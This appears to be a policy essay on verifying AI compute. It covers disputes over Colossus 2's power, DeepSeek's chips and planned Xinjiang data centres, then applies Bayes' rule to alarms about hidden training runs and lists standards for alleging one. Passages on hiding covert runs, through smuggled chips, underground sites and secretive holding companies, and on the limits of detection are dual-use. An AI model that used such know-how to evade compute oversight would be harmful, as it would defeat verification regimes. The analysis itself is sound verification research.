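Public disputes about AI computing have mostly been about how much of it a company has and who owns it. Three prominent disputes concern the power of a data centre in Memphis, the number of chips owned by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the chips that Chinese firms planned to install in the country's western deserts. None led to the confirmed discovery of a hidden training run. They resemble the arguments over the Khushab reactor's power and the size of China's warhead stockpile more than the false alarm over the Syrian cotton mill.

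### A gigawatt at Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI replied two days later that the site would probably not reach one gigawatt until May. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) ("Elon Musk has exaggerated again") reproduces both posts.

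Outsiders had already measured the site with some success. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there as of 22 August 2025 and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September and also estimated 200 megawatts. The site's owner, xAI, later became part of SpaceX, whose share-offering document confirmed the number of chips. The cooling estimate was a little low, because the IT equipment drew an estimated 239 megawatts and needed at least that much cooling.

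Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues saw neither a substation nor turbines, the usual signs of heavy electricity use, beside the chillers at Colossus 2. xAI was generating the electricity at a former power station across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and building power lines between the two sites. The lack of a substation was good evidence against an enrichment plant at Lavizan-3, but the same test would have misled an analyst at Colossus 2.

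*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (3DTested, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 2 had about 350 megawatts of cooling by January 2026. Musk's one-gigawatt figure seems to describe the planned machine, which was to have 550,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. If 110,000 chips use about 210 megawatts, 550,000 would use about 1,050 megawatts. Epoch AI argued that the site could not cool that many chips at full power even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier.

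This argument holds even if the cooling estimate was badly wrong. Doubling 350 megawatts, to allow for the largest error Epoch AI considers possible in its model, gives 700 megawatts, still well short of a gigawatt.

Musk's post did not specify what the gigawatt measured, but the claim fails for both IT power and facility power. Cooling capacity lies between the two, so at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4 for such a site, 350 megawatts of cooling implies:

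IT power = 250 to 350 megawatts

facility power = 350 to 490 megawatts

Including Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates had 340 megawatts of IT power, would not have been enough either. Together, the two sites would have had 579 megawatts of IT power and roughly 810 megawatts of facility power.

Readers could also confuse the capacity of the generators with these figures. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, estimated that there were 59 turbines at Southaven in mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Someone who looked only at the turbines could have called Colossus 2 a 1.3-gigawatt data centre, although Epoch AI's latest estimate of its IT power at the time was 490 megawatts.

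| Date | Megawatts | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 200 | Cooling capacity | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| 17 January 2026 | 1,000 | Not specified | Musk, quoted by ITC.ua |
| 19 January 2026 | about 350 | Cooling capacity | Epoch AI, cited by 3DTested |
| 13 January 2026 (later estimate) | 239 | IT power | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | 490 | IT power | Epoch AI |
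| Mid-May 2026 | about 1,300 | Generating capacity | Cleanview |
| June 2026 | 946 | IT power | Epoch AI |

### When the site reached a gigawatt

Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In November 2025 it forecast that the site's facility power would pass one gigawatt in February 2026, about 12 months after construction began. That was in line with xAI's own projection. In January Epoch AI moved the date to May.

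Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power imply about 690 megawatts of facility power on 6 April and about 1,320 on 15 June, so the site probably passed one gigawatt of facility power between those dates. The January forecast was about right, the November forecast was roughly two to four months early, and Musk's announcement came between two and a half and five months too soon. His date for 1.5 gigawatts was further off, because Epoch AI expects the site to have that much IT power in the first quarter of 2027.

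In a second forecast from November 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's data centre in Abilene to pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. This forecast also seems to have been too early, by about four months. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's public log of changes to its database, records an increase in the site's IT power from 618 to 824 megawatts on 1 November. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, only the second figure puts the site above a gigawatt. The log entries may lag behind events at the site. Two cases are also too few to show that Epoch AI's forecasts are generally too early.

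The figure of 946 megawatts is less independent than it looks. SpaceX had disclosed two groups of computers using 210 and 220 megawatts and expected a third phase to add over 400. Epoch AI added these together and applied its usual 14 per cent allowance:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 megawatts

Epoch AI then checked the result against the equipment it could see. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. Both are lower than the company's figures but close enough to make those figures credible. An analyst who cited SpaceX's disclosure and Epoch AI's estimate as two separate confirmations would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

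SpaceX's own accounts of its computing power are hard to reconcile. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document dated 1 June, gives "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power" for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. But the two groups of computers that SpaceX described as already online at Colossus 2 account for only 430 megawatts. The other 570 megawatts would have to come either entirely from Colossus 1, which Epoch AI thinks cannot use that much, or partly from the third phase.

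Even so, SpaceX told investors in the same document that xAI had been the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. That wording could cover a site somewhat below a gigawatt, but Colossus 2 had been at about a quarter of a gigawatt in January. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* says that SpaceX was reporting a total of 1.4 gigawatts by its second-quarter results. Epoch AI's figures for the two sites total about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power, so by then the company and the outside analysts roughly agreed.

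The project was real, but it had not reached the stated size when Musk announced it. Some of the press reported the plan as already achieved. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* repeated his claim as fact. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis had already put "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in the headline of an article that found about 200 megawatts of cooling. A reader who saw only the headlines might have thought two separate sources supported Musk's claim.

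### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at mathematics and programming. A month earlier it had published a technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. According to that report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = about 1,361 hours, or 57 days

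DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the total spending of American companies.

On 23 January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, offered another explanation of DeepSeek's success. He told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips and could not talk about them because of American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of the H100 to China since 2022. Until late 2023, Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which it had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with those rules. Wang was therefore alleging both a large stock of chips and a breach of export controls, but he did not present evidence for either.

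Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had posted a similar number two months earlier, more than 50,000, but for "Hopper" chips. Hopper is the Nvidia family that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that was still legal to sell to China in January 2025. At the end of January, SemiAnalysis said that 50,000 Hopper chips were not the same as 50,000 H100s. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. If Wang's figure came from Patel's, Wang had described a mixed stock, much of it legal, as made up entirely of restricted chips. The two statements would then be a single estimate, like the repeated figures for China's warheads.

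The figures of 50,000 and 2,048 chips are compatible, because the first covers all the chips DeepSeek could use and the second covers a single training run. A company with 50,000 chips would have needed only about 4 per cent of them for V3, and the others could have been running experiments, training other models or answering users' questions. The costs differ for the same reason. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the stated cost of V3. That estimate was for buying the whole stock, while DeepSeek had calculated the rent for part of it over two months.

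An analyst can't infer how many chips a company has from the computing it used for one training run, or vice versa. DeepSeek's report on V3 could be accurate even if the company had tens of thousands of undisclosed chips. To show that DeepSeek had lied about V3, someone would need records of the run or evidence that the model could not have been trained with the stated amount of computing.

In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers put the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at about 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same rental price. They also acknowledged that the company owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory experiments. These disclosures confirmed that DeepSeek used different amounts and types of hardware for different jobs, but they came from the company itself and did not include its total stock of chips.

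The allegation about restricted chips remained in dispute. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia responded that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published evidence that outsiders could check.

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled chips of a newer generation. According to the report, smugglers had installed the chips in data centres outside China, where the chips passed inspection, and then dismantled the servers and shipped them on. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this but would pursue any tip. Of the claims in these three disputes, this one is closest to an allegation of a hidden training run, because it concerns how DeepSeek was using the chips as well as how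 many it had. But the report relied on unnamed sources and was not a confirmed discovery.

### Data centres planned in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres, mostly in the desert region of Xinjiang. Its reporters found the figure in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. They also visited Xinjiang and saw construction under way.

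The documents were good evidence of what the companies wanted to build, but much weaker evidence that the companies had the chips or knew how to get them. Developers sometimes announce ambitious projects to attract investors or win official approval, and a company that fails to obtain one type of chip can install another. Construction does not reveal which chips a company will use, because a data hall for Nvidia chips looks much like one for Chinese chips.

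People familiar with American investigations told Bloomberg they thought about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in China. They had seen no sign of a smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 and gather them in one area. Nvidia also argued that building data centres from smuggled chips made little sense, because it provides service and support only for authorised products.

The officials' doubts are a reason not to treat the plan as a count of chips actually held, but their own figure was uncertain too. A month earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low end fits the officials' view, but the middle estimate would make 115,000 chips possible in principle.

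Satellite images would have been of limited help in choosing between these estimates. By SpaceX's figures, the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 used about 130 megawatts, so 115,000 similar chips would use about 150 megawatts. The companies planned to spread this large load over dozens of sites. Analysts could check whether each site had enough cooling for the planned chips, but to learn which chips, if any, had arrived, they would need delivery records, photographs from inside or testimony from people who worked there.

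Bloomberg's figure is best understood as a total of planned purchases, and it would be wrong to cite it as the number of chips in Xinjiang. Officials doubted that the companies could carry out the plan, but that doubt alone does not make the report a false alarm.

### How the estimates were corrected

Epoch AI's log shows many of its corrections. It gives the date and the old and new values for each change, and separates revisions of earlier estimates from real progress in construction. This is more systematic than the corrections in the nuclear disputes, which often depended on a critic's blog post or a sentence in a later report. But Epoch AI generates the log automatically, and the entries from October and November 2026 do not include reasons for the changes.

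On 1 November Epoch AI raised its estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, in eastern China, from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents because of new construction. Five days later it cut the figure to 53,000. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, so most of the correction came from a revised estimate of which chips were inside. Epoch AI had listed about 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but now listed about 22,800, along with two other Huawei types and 83,600 Nvidia H20s.

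The Wuhu revision shows that an analyst can estimate a site's power consistently and still overstate its computing capacity by more than 80 per cent, and that it is risky to assume a company uses its own products. On the same day, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for another Huawei site, Horinger, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a full report on Horinger with the same date, where readers could look for an explanation.

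Other revisions concern ownership. On 30 October Epoch AI named Meta as the likely owner of the chips at a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and marked the attribution as speculative. It also cut the site's projected computing capacity by 39 per cent and changed the mix of chips it expected there. These changes are probably connected, because a wrong guess about the owner can lead Epoch AI to assume the wrong chips and misjudge computing capacity, even if its power estimate is correct.

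The correction to the Colossus 2 forecast was easier for the public to notice. Epoch AI announced it on X as an "updated analysis", in direct reply to Musk's claim, and news sites reported it. 3DTested and ITC.ua both got the date of Musk's announcement wrong, giving it as Monday 19 January although they reproduced his post, which was dated 17 January. ITC.ua credited its story to the technology site Tom's Hardware, so its agreement with other coverage is not independent confirmation.

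A public log mainly helps readers who return to it. Anyone who copied the figure for Wuhu on 2 November would not have been notified when Epoch AI nearly halved it four days later. The same applies to owners' names. Until 30 October, the database listed VNET, a Chinese data-centre operator, as the owner of the chips at a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It now lists ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, and marks that as speculative too.

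## How likely is an alarm about a hidden training run to be true?

None of the disputes over Colossus 2, DeepSeek and Xinjiang uncovered a confirmed hidden training run, so alarms of this kind have no track record. The probability that an alarm is true depends on how common hidden runs are, how often observers notice a real one and how often they flag a site that has none. If hidden runs are rare, most alarms will be false even when observers are fairly accurate.

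### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4, for example, mean one true case for every four false ones, or a probability of 20 per cent. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before any evidence, the odds that an alarm about a data centre is true come from the base rate, which is the share of all examined sites that host a hidden training run.

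In an invented example, observers watch 1,000 large sites, 2 of which host a hidden training run. They flag 80 per cent of the sites with a hidden run and 5 per cent of the sites without one.

1. Before any alarm, the odds that a given site hosts a hidden run are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499.
2. An alarm is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 times as likely at a site with a hidden run as at an innocent one, so its likelihood ratio is 16.
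3. After an alarm, the odds are 16 to 499, which is a probability of about 3 per cent.

Counting the alarms gives the same answer. On average, the observers raise 1.6 true alarms (80 per cent of 2) and about 50 false ones (5 per cent of 998). The 80 per cent is the probability that a hidden run sets off an alarm, which is easy to confuse with the probability that an alarm is true.

Better detection would hardly help, because an alarm would still be right only about 4 per cent of the time even if the observers caught both hidden runs every time. But cutting the rate at which they wrongly flag innocent sites from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave about one false alarm and raise the probability that an alarm is right to about 62 per cent. Regular monitoring makes such a low rate harder to achieve. If the observers checked every month with a 5 per cent error rate, and their mistakes were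 independent each time, they would flag 46 per cent of the innocent sites at least once a year.

The figure of 1,000 sites is realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, cites a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 500, but that figure comes from the same study, so it isn't separate support. Pilz and Heim thought their count was probably too low.

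They also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100 chips. If observers had to watch all of these for the same two hidden runs, a 5 per cent error rate would produce 500 to 1,500 false alarms, and at most 0.3 per cent of alarms would be true.

### Clues that come together

Suppose the observers in the example find a second clue at a flagged site, also with a likelihood ratio of 16. If the two clues are independent, their ratios multiply to 256. The odds become 256 to 499, a probability of about 34 per cent.

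Multiplying is correct only if the first clue doesn't make the second more likely, either among innocent sites or among sites with hidden runs. Clues about data centres often fail this condition. A building full of AI chips uses a lot of electricity. Its owner hires guards because the chips are expensive, and has commercial reasons to say little. High power use, guards and silence therefore tend to occur together at any valuable commercial site, just as walls, housing and monuments do at some ordinary North Korean sites.

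Suppose that only 5 per cent of all innocent sites have guards, but 60 per cent of innocent sites with high power use do, as do 80 per cent of hidden runs with high power use. Once observers know about the power use, the guards have a likelihood ratio of only 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. They raise the probability from 3 to 4 per cent, rather than to the 34 per cent that the figure for all innocent sites would give. These numbers are also invented, but with real clues too, observers should check how common each new clue is among innocent sites that already share the earlier ones.

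### How common are the clues at innocent sites?

Large cooling equipment is one example. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to need cooling towers or large chillers. In an American government survey, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. If every such AI facility had one, a tower would have a likelihood ratio of about 33 on a building in the smaller group, but only about 2.3 on one in the larger group.

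But these ratios are for telling a data centre from other buildings, not a hidden run from ordinary commercial computing, so an analyst would be wrong to use the ratio of 33 as evidence of a hidden run.

Smaller facilities are hard to distinguish even from ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling resembles the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

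Constant electricity use is also a weak clue, because cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories draw power steadily day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The largest use up to 500 megawatts, more than Colossus 1 uses.

Guards and secrecy are common too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), security cameras are already standard in data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes buildings for classified work that have armed guards, thick concrete walls and computers with no outside connection, and predicts that a government AI project will need even more protection. As more developers adopt such measures against theft, the measures will become less useful to observers as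 signs of a hidden run.

Developers also conceal who is behind a project. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, Cleanview's account of its search in the United States, calls such projects "famously secretive". Meta, for example, used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. A site with an unknown owner is therefore not unusual, at least at the planning stage.

Diverted chips are better evidence of wrongdoing, though not necessarily of a hidden training run. A buyer who wants to evade export controls has reason to hide the chips' origin even if the buyer will use them only to answer customers' questions. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which is around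 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, less than a quarter of the number DeepSeek said it used to train V3.

If a cheater chooses an unusual location, the comparison group changes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible but difficult, mainly because chips need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Maintenance would be much easier underground, and the builders could pass off the digging as mining or civil construction. The comparison group would then be ordinary mines and tunnels, and some detection methods can't tell a data centre from other underground construction.

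### What the published estimates are based on

Researchers have published several estimates about secret AI projects, mostly of how much computing someone could hide or how small a site observers could find. These estimates depend heavily on judgement.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts, are "mostly detectable" if nobody tries to hide them. They base this on Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the threshold comes from a single analysis. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the software's false-positive rate, because software that labelled every building a data centre would have a perfect detection rate too.

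Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to hide the site. They derive a rough upper limit from chip sales. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's two figures are estimates from data, but the figure of around a million is a judgement about what further tracing would find.

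The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, is more optimistic about finding chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports its estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent (80 per cent confidence interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post itself says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

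The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That would fill 150 sites of 10,000 each. A single project could raise the number of covert sites considerably, and finding one of them might lead investigators to the rest. But an estimate of how much China could hide doesn't give the probability that it would try.

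Other numbers are assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the risk that a secret nuclear programme escapes discovery. With constant rates, its formula reduces to:

expected missed programmes = attempts per year × years × share missed

The model assumes that inspectors miss about 10 per cent of secret enrichment, because the IAEA aims to detect about 90 per cent of significant diversions of nuclear material. The 90 per cent figure is a target, not a measured success rate, and detecting missing material at a declared plant is a different task from finding an undeclared plant. The formula also has no term for false alarms, so it would give a perfect score to inspectors who accused everyone.

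*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including some for finding covert projects. It ranks them by "an informal assessment" of their costs and benefits. The ranking can help officials decide where to start, but it doesn't include the detection and false-alarm rates that Bayes' rule requires.

### If the base rate is unknown

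The worked example assumes a base rate, but nobody knows how many hidden runs there are. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that none exist or that observers have missed them. The table therefore shows the probability that an alarm is true for several invented base rates. The first column of results uses the original alarm, the second adds an independent clue of the same strength, and the third uses the original alarm with a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent.

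| Hidden runs per 1,000 sites | Likelihood ratio 16 | Likelihood ratio 256 | Likelihood ratio 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| 20 | 25% | 84% | 94% |
| 100 | 64% | 97% | 99% |

The uncertainty therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't justify ignoring the base rate. Someone who concludes from a likelihood ratio of 16 that a flagged site probably hosts a hidden run is assuming that more than 1 site in 17 hosts one, and should be prepared to defend that assumption. They could argue, for example, that a credible tip led them to the site, which would make a hidden run more likely there than at a site chosen at random, even before counting the new evidence.

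The base rate of hidden training runs also depends on the rules in force. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about new models, but little need to hide large data centres from governments. A treaty that banned or limited training would give some companies and states a reason to cheat. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says it is plausible that companies would want secrecy even without a treaty, if AI systems that do AI research could become extremely powerful within months. Leaks, foreign spies and the possible need to train on customers' interactions would make the secret harder to keep.

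Strict enforcement could deter some cheating. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the group as saying that a covert project in its scenario had a less than 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so the attempt would not be worthwhile. The reader replied that a government might join the agreement and cheat simply to slow its rival down. On that view, a low chance of winning would not keep the base rate of cheating low.

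A treaty would also make some clues stronger. If it required every large data centre to register, far fewer innocent sites would be unregistered than now. Finding an unregistered one could then justify much more suspicion, even if the number of cheats stayed the same.

### The costs of a false accusation

A falsely accused company could lose customers and investors, and would find it hard to clear its name. To prove that none of its computers had done secret training, it might have to open confidential job records for every site it uses, including its customers' data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes verification hardware and a jointly checked data centre that could examine such information without revealing it. It estimates that checking whether data centres follow rules could become possible within a few years, given serious effort.

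Staff and local officials could also be in danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* mentions an attacker who shot at the house of an Indianapolis councilmember after a vote to approve a data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The attack shows how angry some people already are about ordinary sites, though it had nothing to do with a hidden training run.

A false alarm about another state could speed up the race that a treaty is meant to slow. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress, and notes the panic that followed DeepSeek's R1. Several analysts concluded that Washington should tighten export controls rather than accelerate its own work, so an alarm doesn't have to lead to a race. But some strategists have proposed that states deter each other by sabotaging dangerous AI projects,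 with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Under such a policy, a mistake like the one about the Syrian cotton mill could start a conflict.

False alarms also weaken later warnings. In the worked example, officials would receive about 31 false alarms for every true one, and might reasonably stop investigating alarms. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* worries that if automated inspectors produced many false positives, a cheater could persuade the other side to disregard true alarms too.

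### Why inquiry needs less evidence than accusation

A 3 per cent chance of a hidden run may still be worth looking into. An observer can compare the costs with a simple rule, which is to act if:

probability that the claim is true > C ÷ (B + C)

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is true exceeds C ÷ (B + C), where B is the benefit of acting if the alarm is true and C is the harm of acting if it is false. In an invented example, a discreet inquiry brings a benefit of 100 if there is a hidden run and does harm of 1 if there isn't. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent, so an alarm with a 3 per cent chance of being true would justify the inquiry.

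A public accusation does much more harm than a private inquiry if it is wrong, and its benefit should include only what it adds to the inquiry. If the harm is 100 and the additional benefit is 25, an accusation is justified only when the alarm is at least 80 per cent likely to be true (100 ÷ 125). On these numbers, even the improved alarm, at 62 per cent, would not justify an accusation.

An inquiry can also change the probability. If investigators looked into an alarm with a 3 per cent chance of being true and found evidence 100 times as likely with a hidden run as without one, the probability would rise to about 76 per cent. They might instead find an ordinary explanation and drop the matter without the owner facing a public accusation.

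A tip or a satellite image can be a good reason to look further without being proof. Nuclear inspectors already work in stages. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), their search for secret facilities starts with tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer and with their own limited information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that satellite images and open sources are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

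The strongest argument for accusing someone on weak evidence is that a missed case could be far worse than a false alarm. If a hidden run might lead to a catastrophe that only a public accusation could stop, B might be 10,000 instead of 25. With the harm of a false accusation still at 100, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent, and the original alarm would be enough to justify an accusation. But this assumes that the accusation would prevent the catastrophe and that no private step could do the same. The argument also applies to every alarm of the same quality, so the observers in the example would have to accuse all 50 or so innocent sites.

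Private inquiries have risks. A developer who learns of one could delete records or move the work elsewhere, and officials might bury a finding that embarrassed an ally. Independent analysts can't compel a company to answer. These are reasons to gather outside evidence before contacting the owner, and to involve more than one trusted body, such as a regulator and an independent evaluator. If they all refuse to act on strong evidence, the case for going public becomes much better, but their refusal doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

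## What should be shown before a hidden training run is alleged?

An analyst who alleges a hidden training run needs evidence both that somebody trained a large model and that they concealed it. An unannounced building doesn't show that anyone trained a model there, and a company that trains a model without announcing it may still have told the authorities.

### Nine requirements

Existing guidance for open-source analysts deals mostly with reading images and wording conclusions. The nuclear errors suggest a longer list. Before publishing an allegation, and in some cases afterwards, an analyst should:

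1. State the exact claim, with the place, the dates and the unit of every quantity. The Institute's estimate of the Khushab reactor's maximum power became a headline about bombs per year.
2. Separate observations from inferences. Satellites showed traffic at Wollo-ri, but Lewis told CNN that the site was making nuclear weapons.
3. Trace every number to its origin. Karber's 2,350 Chinese warheads probably went back, through bloggers and an online essay, to an article from 1986.
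4. List the innocent explanations and look for the evidence each would leave. North Korean newspapers had covered the supposed missile islands near Sohae as land reclamation.
5. Ask the operator, its suppliers and its former staff. Krüger learned the origin of the Syrian cotton mill by telephoning the engineer who built it.
6. Name in advance an observation that would prove the claim wrong. Cochran did this for Khushab when he calculated how many cooling towers a 1,000-megawatt reactor would need.
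7. Ask a rival to review the work. The Institute admitted that its central staff had not properly vetted the claim about Sanjarian.
8. Publish the data where that is safe. Seismologists could show that the event of May 2010 resembled an earthquake because they had the same recordings as the scientists who had called it an explosion.
9. Keep a visible record of corrections. In April 2026 The Intel Lab's website still described the film set at Sanjarian as a probable concealment site.

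Some of this information is easy to provide. According to Krawec, an annotated satellite image should always include its date, its provider and a north arrow, and coordinates are useful too. With these details, a critic can buy the same image and check it.

It is much harder to name an observation that would disprove a claim about training. Outsiders can see a cooling tower, but the company holds the records that would show its computers were only answering customers' questions. The analyst can still specify which records would disprove the claim and who holds them, and promise to withdraw the claim if a trustworthy outsider reads them and finds no hidden run.

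An analyst should first save copies of web pages, permits and images, then approach suppliers and former staff, and contact the operator last, because questions alert it to the investigation. The operator should still have enough time to answer properly before publication. The analyst should keep some material private, including the names of people who spoke in confidence and details of a site's security that would help thieves or attackers.

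### An invented 300-megawatt site

In a hypothetical case, an analyst finds a large new building outside a town. The permit names only a holding company, and no tenant has announced itself. The site's facility power appears to be about 300 megawatts. The table shows what the analyst could fairly write as more evidence arrives.

| What the analyst has | What the analyst can write | What remains open |
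|---|---|---|
| Images of a wide, flat-roofed building with cooling units, rows of generators and a substation | "Probably a large data centre" | It could be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
| A count of the cooling units and the electricity company's figures | "A data centre with a capacity of roughly 300 megawatts" | How much of that it uses |
| Delivery records or photographs from inside | "It contains AI chips" | Whether the chips train models or run them |
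| A lease or company filing | "Developer A appears to rent it and has not announced this" | What Developer A does there |
| Job records, or several people who worked on the run | "Developer A trained a large model there" | Whether it told the authorities |
| A legal duty to declare the run, and the authorities' confirmation that nobody did | "An undeclared training run" | Whether the omission was deliberate |

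Even identifying a building as a large data centre takes some care. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, and that a substation next to a data hall may supply something else.

The 300-megawatt figure should come with a range. Colossus 1 had a published capacity of 300 megawatts, but the Federation reports that calculations from the site's cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500. Information from the local electricity company can help narrow the range. In Memphis, the company published a map showing that one planned substation would supply 150 megawatts. Satellite images showed another substation of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts, and the company later announced that xAI had requested that amount.

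With an estimate of the power, the analyst can work out what the site could do. At the ratio of 1.4 that Epoch AI uses for most operators, the computers could draw about 214 megawatts. If their chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and averaged 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. From October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a presidential order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At this site, a run of that size would take:

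10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

The whole run could therefore start and finish between two satellite images. This is a reason for governments to take sites of this size seriously, but it doesn't make it more likely that a run took place.

A lease might then connect the building to a developer. The developer's silence would add little evidence, because commercial secrecy is normal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly. Public evidence will normally go no further than the lease, so an accurate report would be that Developer A appears to rent a data centre of 200 to 500 megawatts, and that outsiders don't know what its computers are doing.

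To go further, the analyst needs internal records or people who saw the work. An engineer who set up the run is a much better source than a technician who noticed the building's high power use and assumed the cause was a training run. Two employees who heard the same rumour count as one source.

Even a proven run is "undeclared" only if somebody had a duty to declare it. Where no such rule applies, "unannounced" is accurate. If the developer had publicly promised to pause training, as OpenAI did in September 2026, the analyst could also write that the run contradicted that promise.

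### Who could settle the matter?

States have signed agreements that let IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Syria in 2011 over the destroyed reactor. No international body has comparable powers over AI training.

The European Union comes closest with its AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. But these rules cover models that companies offer in Europe and exempt military ones, so they would not cover a government that secretly trained a model for its own use.

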